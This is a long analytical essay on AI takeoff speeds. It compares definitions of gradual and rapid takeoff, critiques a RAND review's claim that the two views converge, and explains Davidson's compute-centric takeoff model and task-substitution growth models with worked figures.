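# Are gradual and rapid AI takeoff really different? What growth models imply

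## What gradual and rapid takeoff mean, and the claim that they overlap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from limited ability, or limited effect on the world, to AGI and beyond. The part before AGI is called the run-up, and the part after it, up to AI far beyond human ability (superintelligence), is called the aftermath. Forecasters have long disagreed about how fast takeoff will be, with estimates ranging from days to many decades.

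"Cognitive tasks" include more than office work. In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) counts any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive work therefore includes processing what the problem looks and sounds like, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the physical work is excluded, and AI would need robots to do it.

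Many arguments about takeoff measure its speed by the growth of gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. It has lately grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, and in one year 100%. In the historical series that Davidson uses, the doubling that ended in 1820 took 223 years, the one that ended in 1913 took 33, and the five since then took between 15 and 31 years each. So a four-year doubling, which counts as a sign of *slow* takeoff in this debate, would be faster than any doubling in that series.

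Takeoff speed matters mainly because it determines how much time people have. Davidson argues that a fast takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and that fewer people will be paying attention. It also shortens the period when he expects safety work to be most useful, in which researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but don't yet pose the same risk. Progress has less time to spread around the world, so one company or state has a better chance of a decisive lead. If the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a faster takeoff also means that AGI comes later, because the weaker systems before it do less to speed up research.

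### Three definitions of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff from when AI reaches human level to when it becomes superintelligent, so progress before human level doesn't count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists his three bands: a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days.

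Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. Under it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.) The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy any one-year doubling sits inside a four-year interval in which output also at least doubles.

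Davidson restates the idea as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and none since has reached 2. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the agricultural revolution. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 throughout. Davidson's best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by a series of ratios slightly below 2, though he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

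Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, rather than a measure of output. 20%-AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the task with at most a year spent adjusting their software and workflows, even if none does. There must also be enough computer chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so 20%-AI could add something like $10 trillion a year. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his personal odds for the interval, assuming AGI arrives by 2100: about a 50% chance that it lasts under three years, 25% under one year, and 20% ten years or more. He calls these numbers "not robust".

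These definitions differ in what they measure and in which period they cover. Bostrom and Davidson both measure how long AI's capabilities take to grow, which Davidson calls capability takeoff. Christiano measures how long AI's actual effect on the world takes to grow, or impact takeoff. Davidson's period ends about where Bostrom's begins, since 100%-AI is AGI with enough chips to run it everywhere. Christiano's definition does not mention AGI, but it depends on whether AI has a large effect for some years before it has an enormous one, and most people in the debate take that to be a question about the period before AGI.

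It is easy to invent histories that get opposite labels. Neither of these two is a forecast.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 20%-AI | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| 100%-AI | January 2042 | September 2030 |
| Superintelligence | three days later | 2060 |
| World output | doubles from 2036 to 2040; first one-year doubling in 2043 | grows 3% a year to the end of 2031; doubles in 2032 |
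| Bostrom's definition | fast | slow |
| Christiano's test | slow | fast |
| Davidson's measure | 12 years, long by his odds | 8 months, short by his odds |

Suppose that in history A, people have twelve years of increasingly useful AI, and then within a few days it advances too far for them to follow. In history B, human-level AI arrives with almost no warning, and then limits in hardware or theory keep it near that level for a generation. A 2029 prediction of slow takeoff would be right in A and wrong in B if "slow" describes the approach to human-level AI, and the reverse if it describes progress after that point.

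Christiano's test and Davidson's measure can also give conflicting results, although both concern the run-up. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In an invented example, total output starts at 100, of which AI supplies 0.25. AI's part quadruples every year while the rest grows at 3%, so total output over the next five years is about 104, 110, 125, 176 and 372. AI's part grows at the same rate throughout, yet total output rises by only 76% over the first four years and more than doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. A technology can grow steadily for years while its share of the economy is still too small to noticeably affect total output.

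Davidson trusts forecasts of capability more than forecasts of impact, because forecasting impact requires the same assumptions plus several more, about regulation, physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing organisations. He still thinks impact is probably more important. He also concedes that his capability measures are hard to observe and may be artefacts of a growth model. Statisticians already measure output, but economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

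### Who expects what

Sarma and colleagues ask how quickly AI will improve further once it performs at human level on key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders will see this happen in time to respond. They sort opinion into three positions.

On the gradual view, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. Developers will release each improvement, and its effects will be visible before the next large one. AI will take years to go from human level to well beyond it. Sarma and colleagues attribute this view to Christiano, and they cite Davidson for the further claim that weaker AI will have transformed the world before AGI arrives. They add that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AGI arrives very early, may also be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because the date AGI arrives doesn't determine how quickly AI improves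 afterward.

The rapid view rests on a feedback loop. If AI can do most of the work of AI research, each improved AI can help build a better one, and years of progress could fit into months or weeks. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1966. Sarma and colleagues cite Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as later sources. Yudkowsky calls it "FOOM", meaning that one project's abilities quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world's. On this view, the loop could run inside a laboratory before AI has had much effect on the economy.

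Sarma and colleagues also describe a persistent-bottleneck view, without naming anyone who holds it. On this view, a decade or more might separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligence. Better algorithms may get steadily harder to find, or the limits may lie in hardware, data or theory, where AI cannot easily help. This differs from gradualism because it rules out the dramatic but continuous acceleration that Christiano expects. History B, in which superintelligence arrives thirty years after AGI, roughly matches what the bottleneck view predicts for the period after AGI.

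The first two camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, presents Christiano as the current advocate of the gradualist view but reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The RAND review cites Davidson on the gradual side, yet he gives about a 15% chance to a run-up of under a year even if AI progress is perfectly continuous. He also guesses that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year, chiefly because so much AI labour would be available for AI research. That would be a moderate or fast takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

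Alexander had used the label "slow takeoff" for the kind of future that Davidson models. After reading Davidson, he called this a mistake and dropped the label, because the model's central forecast has AI going from a fifth of human jobs (by economic value) to all of them in about three years. Growth can be free of sudden jumps and still be very fast. He also noted that the "slow" curve is, in a sense, the faster one. If both curves reach AGI on the same date, the gradual curve is higher at every earlier date, since AI has been doing more all along. "Gradual" is therefore the better word, because it describes the absence of a jump without implying how long the takeoff lasts.

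### What the RAND review claims

Sarma and colleagues write that Davidson's model suggests "the gradual and rapid positions may be less distinct than they appear in practice". They reason that under "many parameterizations", or choices of the model's input values, the world is "already substantially transformed" by the time AI reaches full human-level capability.

They do not say how many settings "many" refers to, or out of what total, and they cite no particular set of runs. The sentence before the claim reports a different result, that even modest automation at the start speeds up progress considerably if AI eventually automates most of the cognitive labour in research and development. That result is about the pace of research, and transforming the world also requires people to use the AI outside research.

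The review also discloses that three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, reviewed the text, checked facts and revised it. The claim may still be right, but this is a reason to check it against Davidson's own figures before relying on it, particularly as the review gives no figures of its own. Sarma and colleagues say elsewhere that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of influential forecasting models, so there is little outside work to consult.

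Two words in the claim need pinning down. One is "transformed". Davidson offers several thresholds that could stand behind it, and they are far apart:

- AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, which he calls a significant impact. That is about 5% of the total.
- World output grows by 5% a year, well above the recent rate and a sign that something strange is going on.
- World output grows by 20% a year, at which point he expects people to struggle to keep up.
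- The growth rate itself rises about tenfold, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. From today's 3% that would mean about 30% a year.

A simulated world could easily pass the lowest of these before AGI and miss the highest.

The other is "full". Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level, while Davidson's endpoint is AI that can do all cognitive tasks. AI would meet the review's definition sooner, leaving less time for the world to change beforehand, so the claim is stronger if "full human-level capability" means Davidson's endpoint. That is the natural reading, since the claim is about his model.

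Sarma and colleagues say their discussion of takeoff is mainly about capability, and they treat the spread of AI through the economy as a separate dispute. But their reason for bringing the gradual and rapid positions together is that the world has changed, which is a fact about impact, not capability. Someone could expect capability to rise rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy lags behind, and this argument gives them no reason to change their view.

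Calling the positions "less distinct" could mean that their definitions overlap. They do, and histories A and B are enough to show it without any model. But this overlap matters little, because someone who expects history A and someone who expects history B would still disagree about nearly every date in the table, even if they agreed that each history is both fast and slow.

The claim could mean that the simulated histories overlap, with the model's world changing greatly before AGI whether the settings give a short run-up or a long one. Anyone with the model can check this by choosing a threshold for "greatly" and counting the runs that meet it. But a high count would not settle the whole disagreement. Davidson uses a framework in which capability rises continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. Yudkowsky doubts that AI slightly short of AGI would have anything close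 to AGI's effect on the world, and counting runs can't test that doubt if every run assumes such AI would have a large effect.

The third possibility is that the practical consequences overlap, so that a government or a laboratory would face much the same situation either way. The words "in practice" suggest this reading, which matters most for a policy review but is also the hardest to establish. Suppose AI is adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AGI follows eighteen months later. The world has changed before AGI arrives, as the gradualists said it would, and people have had warning. But eighteen months is a short time in which to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty, so the people who feared a rapid takeoff were also right to worry. Nor would a large rise in output show how far the leading developer was ahead of the next one, and the worry about concentrated power depends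 on that lead. Much depends on how long passes between AI's first large effects and AGI, which Davidson's model estimates from assumptions about investment, research and automation.

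## How the model turns investment into automation

The model behind the RAND claim is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how this affects the results.

The model measures progress toward AGI by the computing used in the largest training run. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had had a few years to experiment and plan the run. Better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, each FLOP (one arithmetic operation by a computer) counts as two. Effective compute is the total after this adjustment.

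His best guess is that training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10³². The ratio between them, called the effective FLOP gap, is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. For comparison, the largest publicly known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

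### One step of the simulation

At the start of each time step, the program multiplies three numbers:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

"Software" means the efficiency of training algorithms compared with those of 2020, and FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve. Davidson splits the dollars into what the whole world spends on computing and the share of it that goes to the largest run. Because the three numbers multiply, their growth rates add. (His rates compound continuously, so growth of 100% multiplies a quantity by about 2.7 in a year, not by 2.)

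The program then works out which tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess case, AI can do 20% of tasks once the largest run reaches 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. Davidson fills in the thresholds between those points with a method he calls "pretty hacky" in the *Takeoff speeds report*. In any run where the 20% and 100% thresholds differ, AI can therefore do half of all tasks before it can do all of them. This matters for the RAND claim because the model assumes partial automation before AGI. The simulations can only show how long that stage lasts and how much the world changes during it.

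AI also needs enough chips to take over these tasks, but this rarely causes a delay. Training AGI takes so much computing that, on the best-guess figures, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it trained the first one. A refinement to the model lets developers use this surplus to have an AI system make many attempts at a problem and choose the best, which often helps as much as a far larger training run. Davidson thinks this could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller. Including it makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

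Next, the program calculates how much research people and AI do together. Let L be the number of people in software research, C the effective compute that runs AI systems doing the same work, and f the share of research tasks that AI performs. In the simplest version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, total research effort I is:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

Effort depends only on people when f is 0 and only on computing when f is 1. In between, effort grows at a weighted average of their growth rates. Computing grows several times faster than the number of researchers, so effort grows faster as AI takes over more tasks, even if hiring stays the same.

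In the full model, automation raises output less, because the tasks that people still do can limit the total more strongly. The model also reserves a fixed share of hardware research for physical equipment, and a share of software research for computing experiments, because more thinking cannot replace either. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three production functions of this kind, one each for hardware research, software research, and the economy's goods and services. Their inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and a general productivity term.

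At the end of the step, the program updates its three starting numbers. Research improves software and FLOP per dollar, while growth in world output raises spending. If automation lifts output growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Davidson considers this assumption conservative because companies would probably use AI to expand chip production more than they would expand the average industry. The next step begins with a larger training run.

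Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the three feedback loops this creates. In each, better AI automates more tasks, which leads to more investment, cheaper computing or better algorithms, and so to better AI. The loop through algorithms has the shortest delay. Developers can use a better algorithm on all their existing chips right away, but a new chip design helps no one until a manufacturer produces the chip, which sometimes requires building new equipment.

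### How research effort becomes progress

Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model to turn effort into progress. "Endogenous" means that progress comes from research inside the model rather than arriving at a fixed rate. "Semi" means that ideas get harder to find, so a constant amount of research produces slower and slower growth.

Let A be the level of technology, which can stand for either software or FLOP per dollar, and let I be the research effort in a year. The usual form of the equation is:

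dA/dt = k × I^λ × A^φ

The left side is how much A improves per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress in a year. The exponent φ (phi) determines how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, the same effort adds a smaller percentage to A as A rises.

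Solving the equation gives a simpler rule. Add up I^λ over all the years so far and call the total R. Once R is large, A is proportional to R^r, where r = 1/(1−φ). Therefore:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

In other words, each time cumulative research effort doubles, the technology doubles r times. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r for hardware by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending:

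| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar, per year | Growth of cumulative spending, per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative spending gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The returns in the table have fallen over time, and he assumes they will fall further as chips approach physical limits.

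The software figure is much less certain. OpenAI found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, so efficiency grew by about 52% a year. Davidson estimates that spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year over the same period, which makes r about 2.5. He then halves it to 1.25, based on an argument in Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's report estimating how much computing AGI would take. Cotra argues that researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test, so they would probably improve more slowly at something nobody has done before, such as training AGI.

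Even the 2.5 depends heavily on the spending estimate, which Davidson derives from counts of authors on research papers. For two other branches of AI research, the same method gives growth of 36% and 42% a year. Dividing by those rates would give an r of about 1.4 or 1.2 before any halving, though Davidson suspects the rates are too high. Using 2.5 without halving it would shorten takeoff and bring AGI forward by about three years.

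Software becomes harder to improve much faster than hardware does. Each doubling of hardware FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the previous one (r = 5.2), while each doubling of software takes about 74% more (r = 1.25).

Returns depend on *cumulative* effort, though, which slows the response to new money. Suppose annual spending on hardware research has grown at 5% for decades, so that each year's spending is about 5% of the total spent so far. If spending growth suddenly rises to 17%, next year's budget is only a little larger than it would have been, and the total grows at almost the same rate as before. Davidson calculates that the total's growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. If AI instead doubled the year's research effort at once (and λ were 1), the total would immediately grow at 10%, and FLOP per dollar would grow at 52% a year, up from 26%.

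### When investment speeds up

Davidson expects companies and governments to invest far more in AI once they see what it is worth. When he wrote, investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions of dollars a year, but he believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions to world output. He models this change as a single switch, called "wake up", which happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, which he calculates are worth about $3 trillion a year.

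The people and equipment in hardware research increase by about 4% a year before wake-up and about 17% a year afterwards. The number of people in software research grows by about 20% a year before wake-up and 25% afterwards. World spending on computing grows by about 22% a year after wake-up, doubling roughly every three years. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also grows rapidly, up to a cap of about 10%.

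The *Takeoff speeds report* calls its investment numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The 17% falls between the growth of American defence research from 1950 to 1962 (15%) and that of research at the chip designer NVIDIA from 2016 to 2021 (19%). The 22% is based partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War and partly on the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory.

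In the best-guess case, wake-up comes at 6%, so the whole period from 20%-AI to 100%-AI happens after it. Moving the wake-up point a little would therefore change the date of takeoff more than its length. It could still affect the length somewhat, because developers who wake up earlier will have used some of the room for larger training runs by the time AI reaches 20% of tasks. If the largest run already uses 10% of the world's chips by then, developers can no longer speed up the approach to AGI by taking a bigger share.

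Davidson also assumes that AI can automate AI research somewhat sooner than the general economy. His reasons are that coding offers plenty of data to learn from, most of the work requires no physical labour, and researchers know their own tasks well and face fewer regulations when they use AI on them. In the model, research tasks therefore have slightly lower training thresholds. In one of his illustrations, AI might already have automated 40% of research tasks by the time it can readily automate 20% of the general economy, so progress is already fast at the point where he starts measuring takeoff. Takeoff looks slower when measured from 20% to 100% of research tasks instead. His personal median is then five years, compared with three for the general economy.

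### From eight years to twelve to five

Davidson reaches his best-guess estimate in stages. He begins with a toy calculation in which AI does no useful work, as if developers used each new system only for demonstrations. He calculates how long it would take to increase effective compute by four orders of magnitude if people invested at the rates that follow wake-up.

At first, the share of the world's chips used in the largest run grows by about 72% a year, world spending on computing by 22%, FLOP per dollar by about 23% and software by 31%. Compounded continuously, these rates total 148% and multiply effective compute by about 4.4 each year, which Davidson puts at roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude. He also describes the share as tripling each year, but 72% growth is closer to a doubling, which fits his total better. Once the share reaches its cap, growth in effective compute slows to about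 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The average is about 0.5, so crossing the gap takes about eight years.

Davidson then runs the Full Takeoff Model with automation still excluded, and the answer rises to about 12 years. The extra four years come from modelling human investment in more detail, including bottlenecks that the toy calculation ignores. For instance, the full model includes a delay between designing a better chip and producing it. It also separates the chips made in a year from all the chips in use, which increase more gradually when production speeds up, and it allows for researchers getting in each other's way. These all weaken the link between spending and effective compute, but he does not say how much each contributes to the extra four years.

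Adding automation cuts the 12 years to about five, because AI makes the average speed about 2.5 times higher. In the simplified equations of the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's effect on research becomes important before its effect on spending. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI does a fraction f of the tasks, AI contributes f × 100% to the growth of software research effort. This matches the 25% from human investment when AI does a quarter of the tasks. The threshold is also about a quarter for hardware research, but about 45% for spending, because physical capital accounts for half of world output in the model and AI doesn't replace it. Bottlenecks would raise all three thresholds somewhat.

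Davidson's slides break down the speed in a similar way, though with a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a takeoff of about three years. In the decade before takeoff, spending contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computing 0.1. During takeoff, he expects about 0.3 from spending, 0.8 from algorithms and 0.2 from cheaper computing. Spending grows more slowly as developers run out of money and chips, but faster progress in algorithms more than makes up for it.

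Automation affects the RAND claim in two opposite ways. It raises world output before AGI arrives, but it also shortens the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI from 12 years to five, which leaves AI less time to transform anything. The speed-up begins mainly in research, and growth in the wider economy adds to it later. In the best-guess case, AI could readily automate all cognitive work in 2044, so it would have reached 20% in about 2039. Davidson estimates that AI systems short of AGI bring the 100% date forward by about six years.

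### What the model leaves out

The model assumes no deployment lag, so AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable enough, there are enough chips and using it is profitable. Real organisations take longer, so Davidson warns that the model's figures for output growth are almost certainly too high. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which don't deal directly with the public. The model also assumes that people move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they need time to retrain, fewer of them would be helping to improve AI than the model assumes, and AGI would come later.

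The model also leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. A shortage of either could slow takeoff even if computing were plentiful, while a quick way to produce more could speed it up. Davidson notes that, unlike some of the model's inputs, the supply of high-quality data is not doubling every one to three years. The model assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and enlarging the kind of system they already build. If AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, more effective compute may not bring it closer.

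The model also leaves out sudden jumps in AI's abilities. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a large jump around human level, one that delivers more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Such a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap almost immediately, leaving the world little time to change before AGI. To allow for the model's omissions, he adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, mostly because of possible jumps. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the model, because of delays and the work of gathering data.

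Finally, the model does not represent what investors want. Their spending follows fixed growth rates that change when AI passes the 6% threshold, whether or not the investment would pay off. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), also has hardware and software research with semi-endogenous growth, but it makes it costly to expand the stock of chips and other capital too quickly, and its investors look ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, they put large sums into computing before AI produces much value, because they expect enormous returns once it automates most work. Investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI published the model. If investors behave like this, spending could surge long before AI can automate 6% of tasks, and the largest training runs would have less room to grow by the time it can automate 20%.

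## Why output can rise before the last tasks are automated

The RAND claim depends on AI having a large effect while there are still tasks it can't do, which isn't guaranteed. If those tasks limit how much the economy can produce, total output might rise only modestly even if AI takes over most of the work. Growth models represent the strength of this limit with a single number, and economists disagree about its value.

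### How one task limits another

Imagine a health service whose output depends equally on diagnosing patients and treating them. AI multiplies the number of diagnoses by 100, while the amount of treatment stays the same. Output would rise about 50-fold if diagnoses could fully substitute for treatment, but not at all if every treatment needed exactly one diagnosis. Most real production lies somewhere in between.

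The bottleneck parameter, rho (ρ), describes how easily one task can substitute for another. At ρ = 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0, a hundredfold increase in diagnoses, with treatment unchanged, would raise output tenfold. When ρ is negative, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of one leave output finite. The same hundredfold increase then multiplies output by 3.3 at ρ = −0.5, by 2 at ρ = −1 and by 1.4 at ρ = −2. With an infinite increase, the multiples would be only 4, 2 and 1.4. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that limit output in this way, such as treatment here, "weak links".

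Davidson and the economists in this section all use some version of the same formula, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For a large number of equally important tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, it is:

Y = A × (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is general productivity and T_i is the amount of task i that people or AI perform. The integral adds up the tasks. Raising a very large number to a negative power gives a number close to zero, so a task that AI performs in abundance adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the total.

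Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, so as an input gets cheaper, people use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. Spending shifts towards inputs that have not become cheaper, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

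### The smallest and largest gains

Suppose people are spread evenly over all tasks, and AI then automates a share x of them. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so each remaining task now has 1/(1−x) times as many workers. If AI at least matches this higher amount on the tasks it has taken over, the economy performs more of every task by the same factor. Output therefore rises by that factor too, whatever the value of ρ:

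smallest gain = 1/(1−x)

The largest gain comes from unlimited AI labour. The automated tasks then drop out of the sum altogether. What remains is a share 1−x of the tasks, each performed 1/(1−x) times as much as before, and output relative to its starting level is:

largest gain = [(1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1−x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The exponent is 2 with ρ = −1 and 1.5 with ρ = −2. The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation.

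| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest, ρ = −0.5 | Largest, ρ = −1 | Largest, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the largest gain is multiplied by 8 with ρ = −0.5, by 4 with ρ = −1 and by 2.8 with ρ = −2. The strength of the bottleneck therefore matters little at 20% automation, where the largest gains range from 40% to 95%, but a great deal at 90%. All the columns rise towards infinity as automation approaches 100%, because they assume unlimited AI labour.

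The bottleneck's effect on timing is easier to see when the amount of AI labour is finite. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. Once AI can do every task, output is about 100 times its old level, whatever ρ is. But at 75% automation, output is 28 times its old level with ρ = −0.5, 15 times with ρ = −1 and only 8 times with ρ = −2. At 90%, the multiples are 73, 55 and 31. With the weakest bottleneck (ρ = −0.5), most of the increase has happened by this point, while with the tightest (ρ = −2), about 70% of the final output is still to come. Both economies change a great deal before AGI, but AGI itself brings a much larger jump in the second, which is closer to what people who expect a rapid takeoff have in mind.

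Automating more tasks also achieves little without enough AI labour to do them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this for AI research, using the same production function and a fixed stock of chips. If AI could supply as much labour as the human staff, research capacity would double once AI could perform half the tasks. Automating the other half would add nothing, because it would only spread the same chips over more tasks. By the same reasoning, once AI can perform 90% of the tasks, automating more helps only if there is more than nine times as much AI labour as human labour.

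The number of chips available to run AGI depends partly on when it arrives. Davidson's best guess is that there will be a huge surplus of chips by the time anyone trains AGI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AGI needed much less training compute than Davidson thinks, developers could reach it before the world had built enough chips to get near the largest gains.

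### The limit from machines and buildings

So far the formula has included only cognitive work. Davidson's full model also includes a fixed share of tasks that only physical capital (machines, buildings and equipment) can do. He makes a "wild guess" that if AI did all cognitive work, in unlimited quantities but with no extra capital, world output would rise only about sixfold.

That makes the larger numbers in the table misleading as predictions of output. Output can't reach any of the multiples above 6 until people build more capital, and partial automation would raise it less than sixfold in the meantime. The limit for hardware research is much higher, at about 100-fold. Davidson reasons that billions of brilliant, very fast researchers could discover a lot with existing equipment, but couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much with existing technology. Research could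 therefore speed up far more than the economy at the same level of automation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* handles capital differently. It uses the CES formula to combine all labour tasks into a total, T, and then combines T with capital K and a fixed resource F, such as land:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Here α and μ measure how much output depends on capital and on the fixed resource. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent on T is two-thirds. With capital unchanged, an eightfold rise in T then raises output fourfold, and a 64-fold rise raises it 16-fold. In this formula, limited capital reduces every gain but never sets a hard ceiling, so GATE's economy can respond more strongly to very abundant AI labour than Davidson's can.

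Richer economies can also build more capital, which loosens the limit over time. In GATE, the extra cost of building capital quickly rises with the square of the amount added relative to the existing stock. The shorter the time between useful AI and AGI, the more the old stock of machines and buildings matters.

### A bigger economy or a faster-growing one

The effect of an eightfold rise in output depends on how long it takes. Over 10 years, it means average growth of about 23% a year, compared with about 7% over 30 years. If the industrial revolution automated 70% of pre-industrial tasks by value, the largest possible gain with ρ = −0.5 would be 37-fold. Spread over two centuries, that gain would require growth of only 1.8% a year.

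Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish a *level effect*, a one-time increase in output, from a *growth effect*, which raises the growth rate permanently or for a long time. A level effect can produce very fast growth while it lasts. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. In one of their examples, AI automates 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, so output rises up to 100-fold. Growth would average 30% or more a year if the increase took less than about 17 years.

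The formula for the largest gain also gives a growth rate:

growth from automation = (1 − 1/ρ) × the rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks

If the share of tasks people still do shrinks by 2% a year, for example from 50% to 49%, output can grow by about 6% a year with ρ = −0.5 and 3% with ρ = −2. These rates are the same whether people still do 80% of tasks or 8%, so an economy can be mostly automated and still grow at an ordinary pace. For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over a larger fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year than it did the year before.

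Suppose that in a short run-up to AGI, AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to 50% in two years. Even with the smallest possible gain from this automation, output would grow 26% a year, which is above the threshold at which Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up. This result doesn't depend on the bottleneck parameter.

The result does depend on two other assumptions, that people move immediately into the remaining tasks and that capital can be ignored. If workers whose tasks are automated stop contributing instead, the smallest gain disappears, because AI that only matches their old output would leave total output unchanged. Unlimited AI labour would still raise output, but with ρ = −2 growth would be at most 12% a year. Giving capital the same role as in the GATE illustration would lower this to about 8%, which is unusual by historical standards but far below 26%. All of these figures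 also assume that people use the AI as soon as it is ready.

When automation stops, the growth it produces stops too. If some tasks always need people, the economy eventually grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks, even with unlimited AI for all the others.

### What other models predict for partial automation

Trammell and Korinek surveyed growth models with AI and concluded that automating tasks typically speeds up growth and reduces the share of income that goes to workers. The models differ much more on when the speed-up becomes large.

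Many later models build on work that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In the model that Jones and Tonetti describe, people and machines never get better at any given task, and automation spreads at a pace set outside the model. Bottlenecks can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas. Growiec reaches a similar conclusion about complex tasks with many steps. Automating some steps increases the demand for human work on the others, and the shortage of people then limits growth until AI can do the whole task.

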